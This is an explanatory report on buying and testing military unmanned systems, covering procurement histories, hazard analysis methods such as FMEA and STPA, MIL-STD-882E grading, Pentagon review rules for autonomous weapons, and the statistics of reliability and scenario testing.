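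Between 1978 and 1987 the estimated cost of the programme rose from $563 million to about $2 billion, while the number of aircraft fell from 780 to 376. The estimated cost per aircraft, including development and ground equipment, therefore rose from about $0.7 million to $5.4 million. Complexity did not cause all of the increase, since the Army also lengthened the schedule by withholding a year's funding. The Army abandoned the programme soon after the test.

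### The Navy's large unmanned vessels

Thirty-five years later, GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) reported that the Navy planned to spend $4.3 billion on 21 unmanned ships and submarines over five years. That estimate did not include the "digital infrastructure", the data stores and software that the vehicles' artificial intelligence would need to replace a crew.

GAO made seven recommendations, including a full cost estimate, a single schedule for all the vessels and measurable criteria for deciding when a prototype was ready to become a programme. The Navy broadly agreed, but by September 2024 it had carried out none of them fully and only one partly. GAO had withdrawn another because it thought the remedy should cover more than vessels. The Navy said it already had criteria for prototypes, but GAO had read them and found them "vague and subjective". Vague criteria are convenient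 for a programme office because no prototype can clearly fail them. The Navy also said it had already completed the schedule, but gave the auditors no evidence.

GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the public version of a secret report from March 2025, traces such problems to the budget. GAO's auditors interviewed more than 200 officials and found that separate parts of the Navy managed surface vessels, submarines and aircraft, so an unmanned ship had to compete for money with manned ships. This encouraged each programme to propose a particular vessel and fix its requirements at the outset. The Navy did this with its two largest unmanned maritime projects, the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel and the Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle. Both then had the kind of problems that, in GAO's experience, cause long delays and leave a navy with equipment designed for an earlier need.

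A focus on individual vessels also hides the technology that they share. The Maritime Executive's *GAO*, an article about the audit, explains that no part of the Navy was dedicated to the sensors and other technology that every type of unmanned craft needed. Software that could help any vessel recognise a fishing boat is harder to picture in a budget hearing than a hull, and no single fleet has a strong reason to pay for it.

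Senior officers had known for more than a decade that the organisation needed to change, but they kept leaving before they could change it. From 2015 to 2018 the Navy had two offices responsible for every kind of unmanned system, but it closed both within a few years. In late 2025 it tried again and moved about 200 projects from 25 programme offices into one. The new office has set up a "marketplace" for medium-sized unmanned vessels, in which companies must develop a working boat before the Navy commits money. A company that is too optimistic about its boat therefore loses its own money. But having spent that money, it also has a strong reason to demonstrate the boat only in conditions where it works well, so the Navy will still need to run its own tests.

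GAO listed all three of its new recommendations as open when it published them in June 2026. It finished its fieldwork before the reorganisation, so the audit provides good evidence about the old arrangement but none about the new one. The public version also lacks the kind of detailed test results that make Aquila a clear case.

### The case for speed

After eight years of development, Aquila still had a radio link that spoiled its pictures. Supporters of faster buying argue that troops discover such conflicts sooner when they have the equipment, and the weapons company Anduril defends its own frequent test failures in much the same way.

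Hegseth's July 2025 memorandum applies this idea to small drones. TWZ's *Pentagon Just Made A Massive, Long Overdue Shift To Arm Its Troops* (2025) quotes it at length. Drones of up to 55 pounds now count as "consumable", like ammunition, and most no longer need to meet airworthiness requirements. Colonels and Navy captains can buy and test them directly. The aim was to give every squad cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026.

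The policy is sensible for a machine of this size, because units can accept losing a few in crashes and tell the maker why they crashed. Under the memorandum, these locally bought drones must also stay on closed networks, separate from the Pentagon's. In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling, since a software fault in one unit's drones should not spread to anything else.

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (June 2026) covers much larger machines, including unmanned boats and ground vehicles, but leaves out existing major programmes. It gives one official the authority to direct budgets, set safety certification standards, oversee operational tests, decide when a system is ready for mass production and halt fielding.

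An official who controls both the purchase and the later repairs has a good reason to look for faults early, if they stay in the post long enough. But under the order, "speed of execution is paramount", and the same official now oversees the tests that could cause a delay. Central authority has not reliably solved these problems in the past. Steckler notes that a single office has run the F-35 fighter programme since 2001, with more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

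The best recent argument for fast procurement is the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), a one-way attack drone that destroys itself when it hits its target. The Indiana National Guard (2026), which hosted trials of the drone, reports that the Pentagon publicly displayed LUCAS in its courtyard in July 2025 and that American forces used it in operations seven months later, in February 2026. The drone's maker, SpektreWorks, may have had as few as fifteen employees and received a contract worth only $30 million, according to Steckler.

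LUCAS avoided several of Aquila's problems. According to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026), engineers copied it from Iran's Shahed-136, so other armed forces had already shown in war that the basic design was useful. A one-way drone also needs no landing gear, recovery net or long service life. The seven months are counted from a public display, so they understate how long development took.

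Rapid use in combat also does not prove that the drones perform well. The Guard's account praises the schedule but gives no number of launches, hits or failures. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is looking for ways to make more of the drones. Altman (2026), in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, reports a $9 million contract to show that robots can build them at remote sites.

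### When does buying early work?

The American drones that followed Aquila are a rough comparison, since the Pentagon bought several of them quickly. Rodrigues counted eight drone programmes between 1979 and 1997, which together cost more than $2 billion. By 1997 the armed forces had fielded only one of them as an operational system.

After hearing about Israeli successes with drones, the US Navy bought Pioneer without the usual development phase. From 1986 it bought nine systems of eight aircraft each for about $88 million. Many soon crashed, partly because they were difficult to recover aboard ship and partly because other equipment on the ships interfered with their electronics. The Navy spent another $50 million to reach what it called a "minimum essential capability". Pioneer never met its full requirements, but it flew in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Navy found the interference by using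 the drones on real ships rather than after a decade of design.

The Hunter drone shows how buying early can fail. In a 1992 test, it completed only 4 of 11 flights that required one drone to relay signals from another. The Pentagon still ordered seven systems for $171 million in early 1993. Later tests found new faults in the software, data link and engines. After a series of crashes, the Pentagon let the contract expire in 1996. Rodrigues blamed the schedule for leaving too little time to make the off-the-shelf parts work together.

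Predator did better. The Pentagon gave it a 30-month demonstration and sent a few aircraft to Albania in 1995 to support operations in Bosnia. The Pentagon lost two, one to enemy fire and the other reportedly to engine failure, and learned that bad weather caused problems. Engineers added a sensor for bad weather before the drone returned to the region in 1996, and it moved into limited production only after that.

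The timing of the large order seems to matter more than the timing of the first purchase. Predator's users found faults while the Pentagon owned only a few of the aircraft, and the engineers had time to respond. With Hunter, the Pentagon bought more despite clear evidence of trouble. Three programmes cannot prove a rule, however, and Predator may have been a better aircraft.

Ukraine has gone furthest with early purchase. Steckler reports that the country has cut testing and approval of unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told him that if a drone goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". This works when drones are cheap, failures are frequent enough to notice and troops have something else to use. It worked less well for the American Switchblade, which costs about $100,000. Limited early testing had not prepared the Switchblade for Ukraine's jamming.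 It still made up most of the drones delivered under Replicator, a Pentagon project that aimed to field thousands of unmanned systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then.

Steckler recommends matching the amount of testing to the system, with years of evaluation for an advanced fighter and quick field trials for cheap drones. Price is a useful guide to how much testing a system needs, but it can mislead. Thousands of cheap drones may run the same software, so one fault can disable all of them on the same day, and a fairly cheap boat can kill bystanders. The Navy could buy three of the harbour patrol boats early, test them on an empty range with hired wooden boats, and decide in advance which results would cancel the order for the next thirty.

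## How are failures predicted before a system is tested?

Engineers can use hazard analysis to look for a patrol boat's failures long before they have a boat to test, and it costs much less than a sea trial. Testers also use it to decide what to try. For example, they would hire a wooden fishing boat for a trial only if they already suspected that wooden boats were a problem. Two methods are widely used. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start with a broken part and trace its effect on the whole boat. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start with an accident and identify the commands that could cause it.

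### From a broken part to the whole boat

The US military published its first procedure for FMEA in 1949. An analyst lists the parts of a system, writes down each way that a part could fail, and traces the effect on the parts around it and then on the whole system. The analyst also records how anyone would notice the failure and what might prevent it. Three lines for the harbour patrol boat might look like this:

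| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the boat | How the operator would notice | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering motor | Jams with the rudder hard over | Circles at speed | The heading keeps changing | Cut the engine when heading and steering orders disagree |
| Radio receiver | Stops receiving | Ignores orders to turn or stop | Commands get no reply | Second receiver with its own power supply |
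| Throttle actuator | Sticks open | Cannot slow down | Speed does not match the order | Separate fuel cut-off |

If a part has a known failure history, the analyst can also estimate how often each line will matter. An older American military procedure, MIL-STD-1629A, multiplied four quantities:

C = λ × t × α × β

Here λ is the part's failure rate, t is the operating time, α is the share of its failures that take this form, and β is the chance that such a failure leads to the serious outcome. Suppose steering motors fail 50 times per million hours, 30 per cent of those failures are jams, and one jam in five ends in a collision or grounding. Over 2,000 hours at sea, C is 0.00005 × 2,000 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.006. A navy with a thousand such boats, each operating for that long, should expect about six of these accidents.

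Many civil manufacturers use a cruder score. They rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. A deadly fault rated 10, 2 and 3 gets 60 points, the same as a minor fault rated 3, 5 and 4.

FMEA is good at finding a single part whose failure would disable the boat, such as a steering motor with no backup. But it usually considers one failure at a time, and it only covers problems that start with a part failing. It could find no problem with the patrol boat's compass or autopilot, because each works exactly as its supplier specified.

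### From an accident to an unsafe command

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to predict accidents in which every part works as designed. She treats safety as a control problem in which people and software must send the right commands at the right time. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems includes STPA among its methods for planning tests.

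Suppose a camera fault ends a patrol and a manned support boat tows the patrol boat home. The patrol boat's engine still works, and its software is still running and can command the throttle.

The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent, which here are death or injury and damage to either boat. The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are the conditions that could lead to those losses. The main hazard is that the patrol boat produces thrust while a towline connects it to another vessel. The patrol boat could then surge past the support boat, drag it sideways by the line and roll it over.

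The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. The operator ashore sends orders to the steering software, which sends commands to the throttle, which controls the engine. Engine speed goes back to the software, and position and pictures go back to the operator. The diagram also includes the support boat's crew, who can see the patrol boat and radio its operator but cannot control its engine. No line in the diagram carries information about the tow to the software.

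For each command in the diagram, STPA then has the analyst consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the throttle command, they are:

| Way of being unsafe | Example under tow |
|---|---|
| Given when it causes a hazard | The software commands thrust while the towline connects the boats |
| Not given when needed | The software does not command neutral when the crew take up the tow |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software restores thrust before the crew have cast off the line |
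| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software uses a short burst of thrust to slacken the line, but keeps it going after the line is slack |

The last step is to work out why each unsafe command might happen. The command in the first row has at least four plausible causes:

- The software is still trying to hold a position. It registers the tow as drift in a current and applies thrust to go back.
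- The boats pass behind a headland, and the lost-link programme starts to drive the patrol boat home.
- The operator has pressed "pause" and told the crew that the boat is safe, but the button only suspends the patrol plan.
- The computer restarts after a dip in power and resumes the last speed it was given.

No part has to break in any of these cases. In the first, every sensor reading is correct.

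The analyst can now write a design constraint that the boat must not produce thrust while a towline connects it to another vessel. A rule in the steering software would enforce this poorly because the software has no information about the towline. A better design uses a switch beside the towing point to physically disconnect the throttle from the software, with a light that the support crew can see. The engine would restart only after the crew released the switch and the operator gave a new order. The analyst also has to check the remedy, because a boat without thrust cannot steer away from rocks if the towline breaks.

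A similar accident happened in 2025, when an unmanned boat under tow in a US Navy test suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. The example shows that finding the fault required no new science, but it doesn't prove that an analyst would have found it beforehand, because anyone who works through the example now knows where to look.

FMEA would probably have caught a throttle that stuck open, but not the four causes above unless the analyst treated correct software as a failing part. Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA in a 2019 case study of a collision-avoidance system for cars. Both methods found most types of hazard, but FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. One case study is weak evidence, but the result fits how the methods work, and a programme that has the resources for both should use both.

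### How the military grades a hazard

An analyst who has found several hundred hazards has to decide which ones to spend money on fixing. American programmes use a common standard for this, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, first issued in 2012. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the version amended on September 27, 2023 as current. The amendment added civilian harm to the issues covered by safety reviews of future weapons, according to DeLuca and Vega, two Pentagon safety officials. They reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (October 2024) that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would prepare an edition F if senior officials approved. No edition F appears to have followed.

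The standard combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability:

| Probability | Catastrophic: death, or loss of $10 million or more | Critical: permanent partial disability, three people in hospital, or $1 million to $10 million | Marginal: lost work days, or $100,000 to $1 million | Negligible: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
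| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The towing hazard is Catastrophic because it could kill someone on the support boat. An analyst who considered only the loss of the unmanned boat, which might cost $900,000, would have graded the hazard Marginal. Having no crew aboard justifies a lower grade for many hazards, but only if the analyst has also considered the people nearby.

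The hazard's risk rating then depends on its probability. "Remote" means unlikely but possible in the life of one boat, and "Improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. Nobody has reliable figures for a new boat under tow, so the analyst has to judge which term applies. That judgement also affects who must approve the risk. Under Pentagon policy, a service's acquisition chief accepts High risks, a programme executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager can accept the rest. Changing "Remote" to "Improbable" therefore means that the programme manager, rather than a superior, can accept the towing risk.

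Programmes also have to follow an order of preference when choosing remedies. The best option is to design the hazard out, followed by reducing it through other design changes, adding a protective device, adding a warning, and finally relying on signs, procedures and training. On the patrol boat, a sticker reading "switch off before towing" would fall into this last group and would be the cheapest remedy but also the weakest. The standard advises against using the last group alone for a Catastrophic or Critical hazard.

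Software needs separate treatment. According to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. A pump has a failure rate because thousands of similar pumps wear out in similar ways, but software does not wear out, and a flaw in it has no effect until certain conditions trigger it. The patrol boat might complete a hundred patrols without showing the fault, then accelerate the first time somebody tows it. Its chance of failure depends on how often it is towed, and a software update can make even a long record irrelevant.

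The standard therefore grades software by how much control it has. Category 1 software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can safely intervene in time. In category 2, an independent safeguard has time to act. Category 3 software needs a person or another system to complete its commands, and has independent backups. Category 4 software only informs an operator's decisions, and category 5 software has no effect on safety.

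The software's category and the severity of the possible accident together determine how much checking is required. The throttle software on a boat with no cut-off switch is in category 1, and the possible accident is rated Catastrophic, so the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code and test its safety in depth. If a well-designed switch moved the software to category 3, the programme could leave out the code analysis. A programme that skips required work on the most critical software must record the risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

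This makes it harder to hide missing work behind an invented probability. It helps less with software that learns from data, such as the patrol boat's recognition software, because the software's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that engineers cannot read like ordinary code. The testing guidebook warns that the performance of such "black box" components is unknown in untested situations.

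### The senior review of autonomous weapons

MIL-STD-882 applies to equipment of every kind. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 makes it part of the design rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and adds a senior review for some of the autonomous ones:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
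| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Demonstrations show that the equipment, training and tactics allow it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Tests | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
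| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Before development, the officials must also confirm that the weapon is designed to stay within the time and area its commander intends, and to stop or ask the operator if it cannot. They must confirm that the plan for using it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that fire at objects such as missiles or drones to defend bases and crewed vehicles; supervised weapons that fire at such objects to defend unmanned vehicles; and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 text, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already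 governed cyber systems.

The harbour patrol boat would not get a senior review, because only its operator can choose a target. If the Navy later let the software choose, the boat would need approval as a new autonomous weapon. An approved weapon needs another review if changes to its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. When engineers update the software every few weeks, somebody has to judge when many small changes add up to a substantial one.

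The directive is mainly meant to stop weapons attacking the wrong target. Its definition of minimising failure refers to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against targets that commanders did not intend. An unmanned boat capsizing its tow is not an engagement, so the senior review might never consider that hazard, even for a fully autonomous boat, and the ordinary safety analysis has to find it.

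The senior review dates from the original directive of 2012. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the January 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. Officials may have reviewed some weapons in secret, or programmes may have chosen designs that did not need a review. Choosing such designs could be a good result if it meant a person kept control of targeting.

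The directive's 2023 text still appears to be in force. The Pentagon is not known to have revised it in 2025, and the 2026 update is overdue. In July, Tan argued for updating the directive's definitions without rewriting them completely.

### Legal reviews and the Coons–Reed bill

The directive requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the armed forces plan to buy or modify, so the patrol boat would need one even without a senior review. Many other countries have a similar duty under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires them to decide whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol and carries out reviews under its own policy.

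Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. For an autonomous weapon, the last question is largely an engineering matter. To judge a boat that chooses its own targets, a lawyer needs to know how often it mistakes a fishing boat for an attack craft, and in what weather. Those figures don't exist before development, so the first legal review can only be preliminary.

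In June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write much of the directive into law and so place it outside the authority of the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. The bill would extend the reviews to AI capabilities as well as weapons, and would require the first review before prototyping. The directive requires that review before formal development, which starts later, after the preliminary design review in most programmes. Each approval would last three years, and the Pentagon would have to report to Congress every year until 2037.

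But the bill is weaker than the directive in one respect. It would replace three approving officials with one, the under secretary for research and engineering, who would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding. The current under secretary, Emil Michael, is also responsible for removing delays. The bill also has ten exceptions. One would let the defense secretary use a weapon without continuous human monitoring after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, if no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days.

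The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft of the annual defence act. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would also require records of how weapons select targets and a central database of failures and near misses. It makes the operational test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

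The House passed its own version of the defence act on July 22, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8. The House copy of that text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a section on autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. Neither the Coons–Reed bill nor the defence act had become law by December 8. Negotiators can drop or rewrite a committee's language, so the Senate panel's approval in June does not guarantee that the new reviews will take effect.

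### What the paperwork can miss

Analysts can miss a hazard because they don't think to look for it. STPA gives them four kinds of unsafe command to consider, but they still have to draw the diagram. If they leave out the support boat, the analysis will miss the towing hazard and may look just as thorough. Towing is easy to leave out because it isn't part of the patrol boat's mission. MIL-STD-882 does require analysts to consider every mode of use, including maintenance and transport, and to use accident data from similar systems. The Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* announces a guide with safety principles for managing, designing and operating unmanned systems. A sailor who has towed a disabled boat in a swell may help analysts more than either document.

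The contract also limits what analysts look for. MIL-STD-882 describes many separate analysis tasks, but a contractor has to perform only those named in the contract. If the contract cites the standard without naming any tasks, only the definitions and general requirements apply. The contractor can then truthfully report that it has met the standard, even though the contract didn't require a detailed study of how the parts interact.

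The testing guidebook also recommends an assurance case, which is a written argument that a system is fit for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as "a crew can tow this boat safely", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute. One might be that the switch disconnects the throttle, with a wiring diagram and repeated trials as evidence. Another might be that the throttle stays disconnected after the computer restarts. If nobody has tested a restart, that claim will clearly lack evidence, whereas the omission could easily go unnoticed in a collection of test reports.

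But a team that must deliver an assurance case may collect only the evidence that supports it. Britain, which now has separate rules on dependable military AI, has long required safety cases for its military equipment. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a manned patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it had missed the main dangers and left about four in ten hazards unresolved, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

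A new unmanned boat has no record of safe operation to make people complacent, but its programme manager may still rush the hazard analysis to meet a delivery date. A hazard log with three hundred closed entries may reflect careful work, or entries closed in a hurry before a deadline. One way to tell is to compare how many entries led to a design change with how many led only to a new line in the operator's manual. The Pentagon rarely publishes these logs, so outsiders can seldom make this comparison.

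## How much can testing show?

A hazard log for the harbour patrol boat might list a wooden fishing boat at dawn and propose better recognition software. Engineers then have to find out whether the new software works. One near miss with a hired fishing boat is enough to show that a fault exists, but tests are much worse at showing that no serious fault remains. A run of successes can only put a lower limit on the boat's reliability, and that limit holds only for the version of the software that was tested, in conditions like those of the trials.

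### Why autonomous systems are hard to test

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems starts with the difficulty of specifying what a system should do. Its example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. The rule "the arm shall not contact objects" also forbids the arm to touch the tool. If the engineers list the objects to avoid, the arm may hit something they left out. If they delete the rule because nobody can test it, the designer no longer knows what the arm is supposed to do.

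A system can also meet a requirement that is itself flawed. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), by a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, separates verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that it performs as intended. A patrol boat required to avoid every type of ship on a list could pass verification and still hit a fishing boat if the list omitted fishing boats.

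Software that learns from examples adds another problem because nobody writes its rules. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle whose vision software has learned to stop at a certain shade of red instead of at stop signs. The vehicle would pass every test with a real stop sign, but it would also brake for an awning of the same shade. Testers can record the software's internal state as it runs, but the Department of Defense accepts that these records may not explain what a learned component is doing.

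Good test data are also scarce. Enemies hide their equipment and mislead observers about their tactics, so any data about them are uncertain. Suppliers sometimes refuse to share data with government testers, saying the data are proprietary. The testers then can't check whether the recognition software was trained on pictures that look anything like the harbour.

The number of possible situations also makes testing difficult. The guidebook estimates that weather, light, terrain, traffic, friendly forces and enemy action can combine in "billions to trillions" of ways. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, points out that traditional testing works well for machines that use simple thresholds or combine a few sensors. Such machines have few inputs to vary. On a crewed boat, the crew deals with most of the variety, so testers have never had to cover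 it all.

Finally, the system may change after the test. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that keeps learning in service. After getting stuck on fallen branches, it starts to avoid brown surfaces, which might include a usable dirt road. Test results for such a vehicle are only a "snapshot". Few systems learn in service so far, but ordinary software updates cause much the same problem.

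### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the patrol boat has probability R of completing each patrol without a serious failure, and one patrol does not affect the next. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then R^n. A boat with low reliability can pass a short test by luck, so testers choose *n* so that a boat with reliability R or lower would rarely pass.

If C is the confidence they want, the chance of a lucky pass must be no more than 1 − C:

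R^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95 per cent confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −2.996. Rounding up to whole trials gives:

| Reliability to show | Trials, all without failure | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | One month |
| 99% | 299 | Ten months |
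| 99.9% | 2,995 | Eight years |

Showing that a system's failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Even if all 105 of Aquila's test flights had succeeded, the Army could have claimed only about 97 per cent reliability.

The 95 per cent means that a boat at or below the target would fail at least once in 95 per cent of such tests, not that the boat has a 95 per cent chance of being reliable enough.

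A good boat can also fail the test. One that fails on one patrol in a thousand has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. With one failure, testers need 473 trials in all to show 99 per cent reliability. A programme manager who has booked the range for ten months will be tempted to attribute the failure to the weather and exclude it from the results.

Small tests are still worth running because they catch common faults quickly. A boat that fails on one patrol in five will almost certainly fail at least once in 14 trial patrols.

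### Unlike conditions and new versions

The formula works only if the trials are a fair sample of real patrols. Suppose one patrol in twenty takes place in mist at dawn among wooden boats, and the patrol boat fails on half of those. It then fails on 2.5 per cent of all patrols. If testers picked 299 trials at random from real patrol schedules, they would expect seven or eight failures. If they ran all 299 at noon in clear weather, they might see none and report 99 per cent reliability, but that figure would apply only to those conditions.

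Testers cannot take a random sample of the conditions in a future war, and users also find new uses for equipment. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which engineers designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it, and they could judge whether the new technique was working. If a navy sends an autonomous patrol boat to a new harbour, earlier trials may be a poor guide to how it will behave there, and nobody will be aboard to notice the difference.

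Testing one boat also provides little evidence of how failures will be distributed across a fleet. IDA warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes. A hundred patrol boats could therefore all fail at once in fog, much like cheap drones that run the same software.

Software updates also complicate testing, because a successful trial is evidence about the version that ran in it. Suppose the patrol boat has completed 200 trials without failure when engineers change its recognition software. If testers carry over all 200 successes, they need only 99 more to reach 299. But if the update changed how the boat responds to traffic, the earlier trials no longer count, and 99 successes show only 97 per cent reliability. The Department of Defense recommends statistical methods that give earlier evidence some weight, but somebody still has to decide how much,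 depending on what the update changed.

Software updates can easily arrive faster than testers can repeat their trials. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy platforms on a timescale of decades, but the software and AI models aboard may need to change within days or hours. A boat updated weekly and tested once a day would get seven trials per version. Even if all seven succeeded, they would show only about 65 per cent reliability.

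One response is to limit what each update can affect. In code isolation, engineers separate safety-critical software, such as steering and engine control, from the rest. They test changes to the critical part thoroughly and other changes much more briefly. This saves a lot of work if the other changes really can't affect the critical part. But a seemingly harmless new route planner could send the boat through a fishing ground with nets, which its collision avoidance has never had to handle. Earlier tests of the steering code would not cover those conditions, even though the code had not changed.

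Sofia and colleagues also propose incremental certification, so that approval can keep pace with changes. This is still a plan. They hope to see demonstrations between 2027 and 2029, and fortiss offers itself as a partner for the work.

There is a good argument against waiting for full proof. If the current version fails on one patrol in fifty and engineers have a likely fix, keeping the old version at sea for ten months of trials would be hard to defend. Schmidt and Guertin (2025) accept part of this argument in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They suggest fielding small updates alongside proven systems and letting front-line units test them in a "controlled and reversible way". Both men used to run the operational test office and wrote after the Pentagon had cut it sharply, so they had a stake in the issue.

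For the patrol boat, that could mean putting the update on two boats, repeating a fixed set of old tests to check that nothing else broke, and keeping the previous version ready to reload. This works for faults that show up as near misses, but reloading the old software doesn't undo a collision.

Schmidt and Guertin also argue that skipping tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. That is plausible, though they give no figures to support it.

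### Nine runs, or fifteen

Testers have to choose the conditions for the trials as well as the number of trials. If they vary ten conditions for the patrol boat, with three settings each, there are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Twenty conditions would give about 3.5 billion.

Pairwise testing is a way to choose a few of these. Testers select runs so that every setting of each condition appears at least once with every setting of each other condition. A smaller case shows how it works. Four conditions with three settings each make 81 combinations, but nine runs cover every pair:

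| Run | Light | Visibility | Other vessel | Radio link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noon | Clear | Steel ship | Good |
| 2 | Noon | Mist | Wooden boat | Weak |
| 3 | Noon | Fog | Inflatable | Lost |
| 4 | Dawn | Clear | Wooden boat | Lost |
| 5 | Dawn | Mist | Inflatable | Good |
| 6 | Dawn | Fog | Steel ship | Weak |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Inflatable | Weak |
| 8 | Night | Mist | Steel ship | Lost |
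| 9 | Night | Fog | Wooden boat | Good |

Run 5 combines dawn and mist, run 4 combines dawn and a wooden boat, and run 2 combines mist and a wooden boat. If any of those pairs were enough to make the recognition software fail, the testers would have a chance to see it. But no run combines all three conditions, and it is that combination that endangers the fishing crew. Testers could complete this plan, report that they had covered every pair, and still miss the fault.

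With ten conditions that each have three settings, about 15 well-chosen runs cover all 405 pairs of settings. But there are 3,240 possible combinations of three settings, and each run contains only 120 of them, so 15 runs can cover at most 1,800 and leave at least 1,440 untried. Covering them all would take at least 27 runs, and in practice more. That is still far fewer than the 59,049 runs needed to test every combination of all ten conditions, and the extra runs are worth doing when three conditions could plausibly combine to kill someone.

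Even perfect coverage of the table would leave gaps. "Mist" might stand for a visibility of 500 metres when the trouble starts at 300. The order of events also matters, because losing the radio link before a turn is different from losing it halfway through. The runs can't include a condition that nobody thought of, such as a tow. Hazard analysis, including system-theoretic analysis, helps by suggesting conditions for the table.

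A single successful run per combination is also little evidence of how often the boat would fail there. Fifteen successes would show about 82 per cent reliability even if the runs were a fair sample of patrols. They are not meant to be, because pairwise runs deliberately include rare conditions to find faults. Trials that measure reliability have to include conditions in the proportions that users will meet. A test plan therefore needs both kinds of run, and combining their results would mislead readers.

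The Department of Defense recommends testing in stages, using the results of each round to plan the next. If the boat turns late in run 5, testers can repeat the dawn and mist conditions with different vessels instead of moving on to night. Engineers can also add random variation. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on software that diagnoses a system's own faults. The software's developers tested it with both planned combinations and random draws, known as Monte Carlo testing, and found weaknesses and settings to which it was unexpectedly sensitive.

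### Simulation and the "reality gap"

Computers can simulate encounters that a navy has no time to stage. If each simulated crossing takes one minute, a hundred computers could work through all 59,049 combinations in about ten hours. Nobody would get hurt, and engineers could repeat any run exactly. The 3.5 billion combinations of twenty conditions would take the same computers about 66 years, so engineers would still have to choose which ones to simulate.

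Some simulations can run faster than real time, but the boat's software may not be able to. If it is designed to receive a new camera image every tenth of a second, speeding up the clock can change its decisions. Testers must then either accept slower runs or replace the software with a simplified model, which may lack the fault they are looking for.

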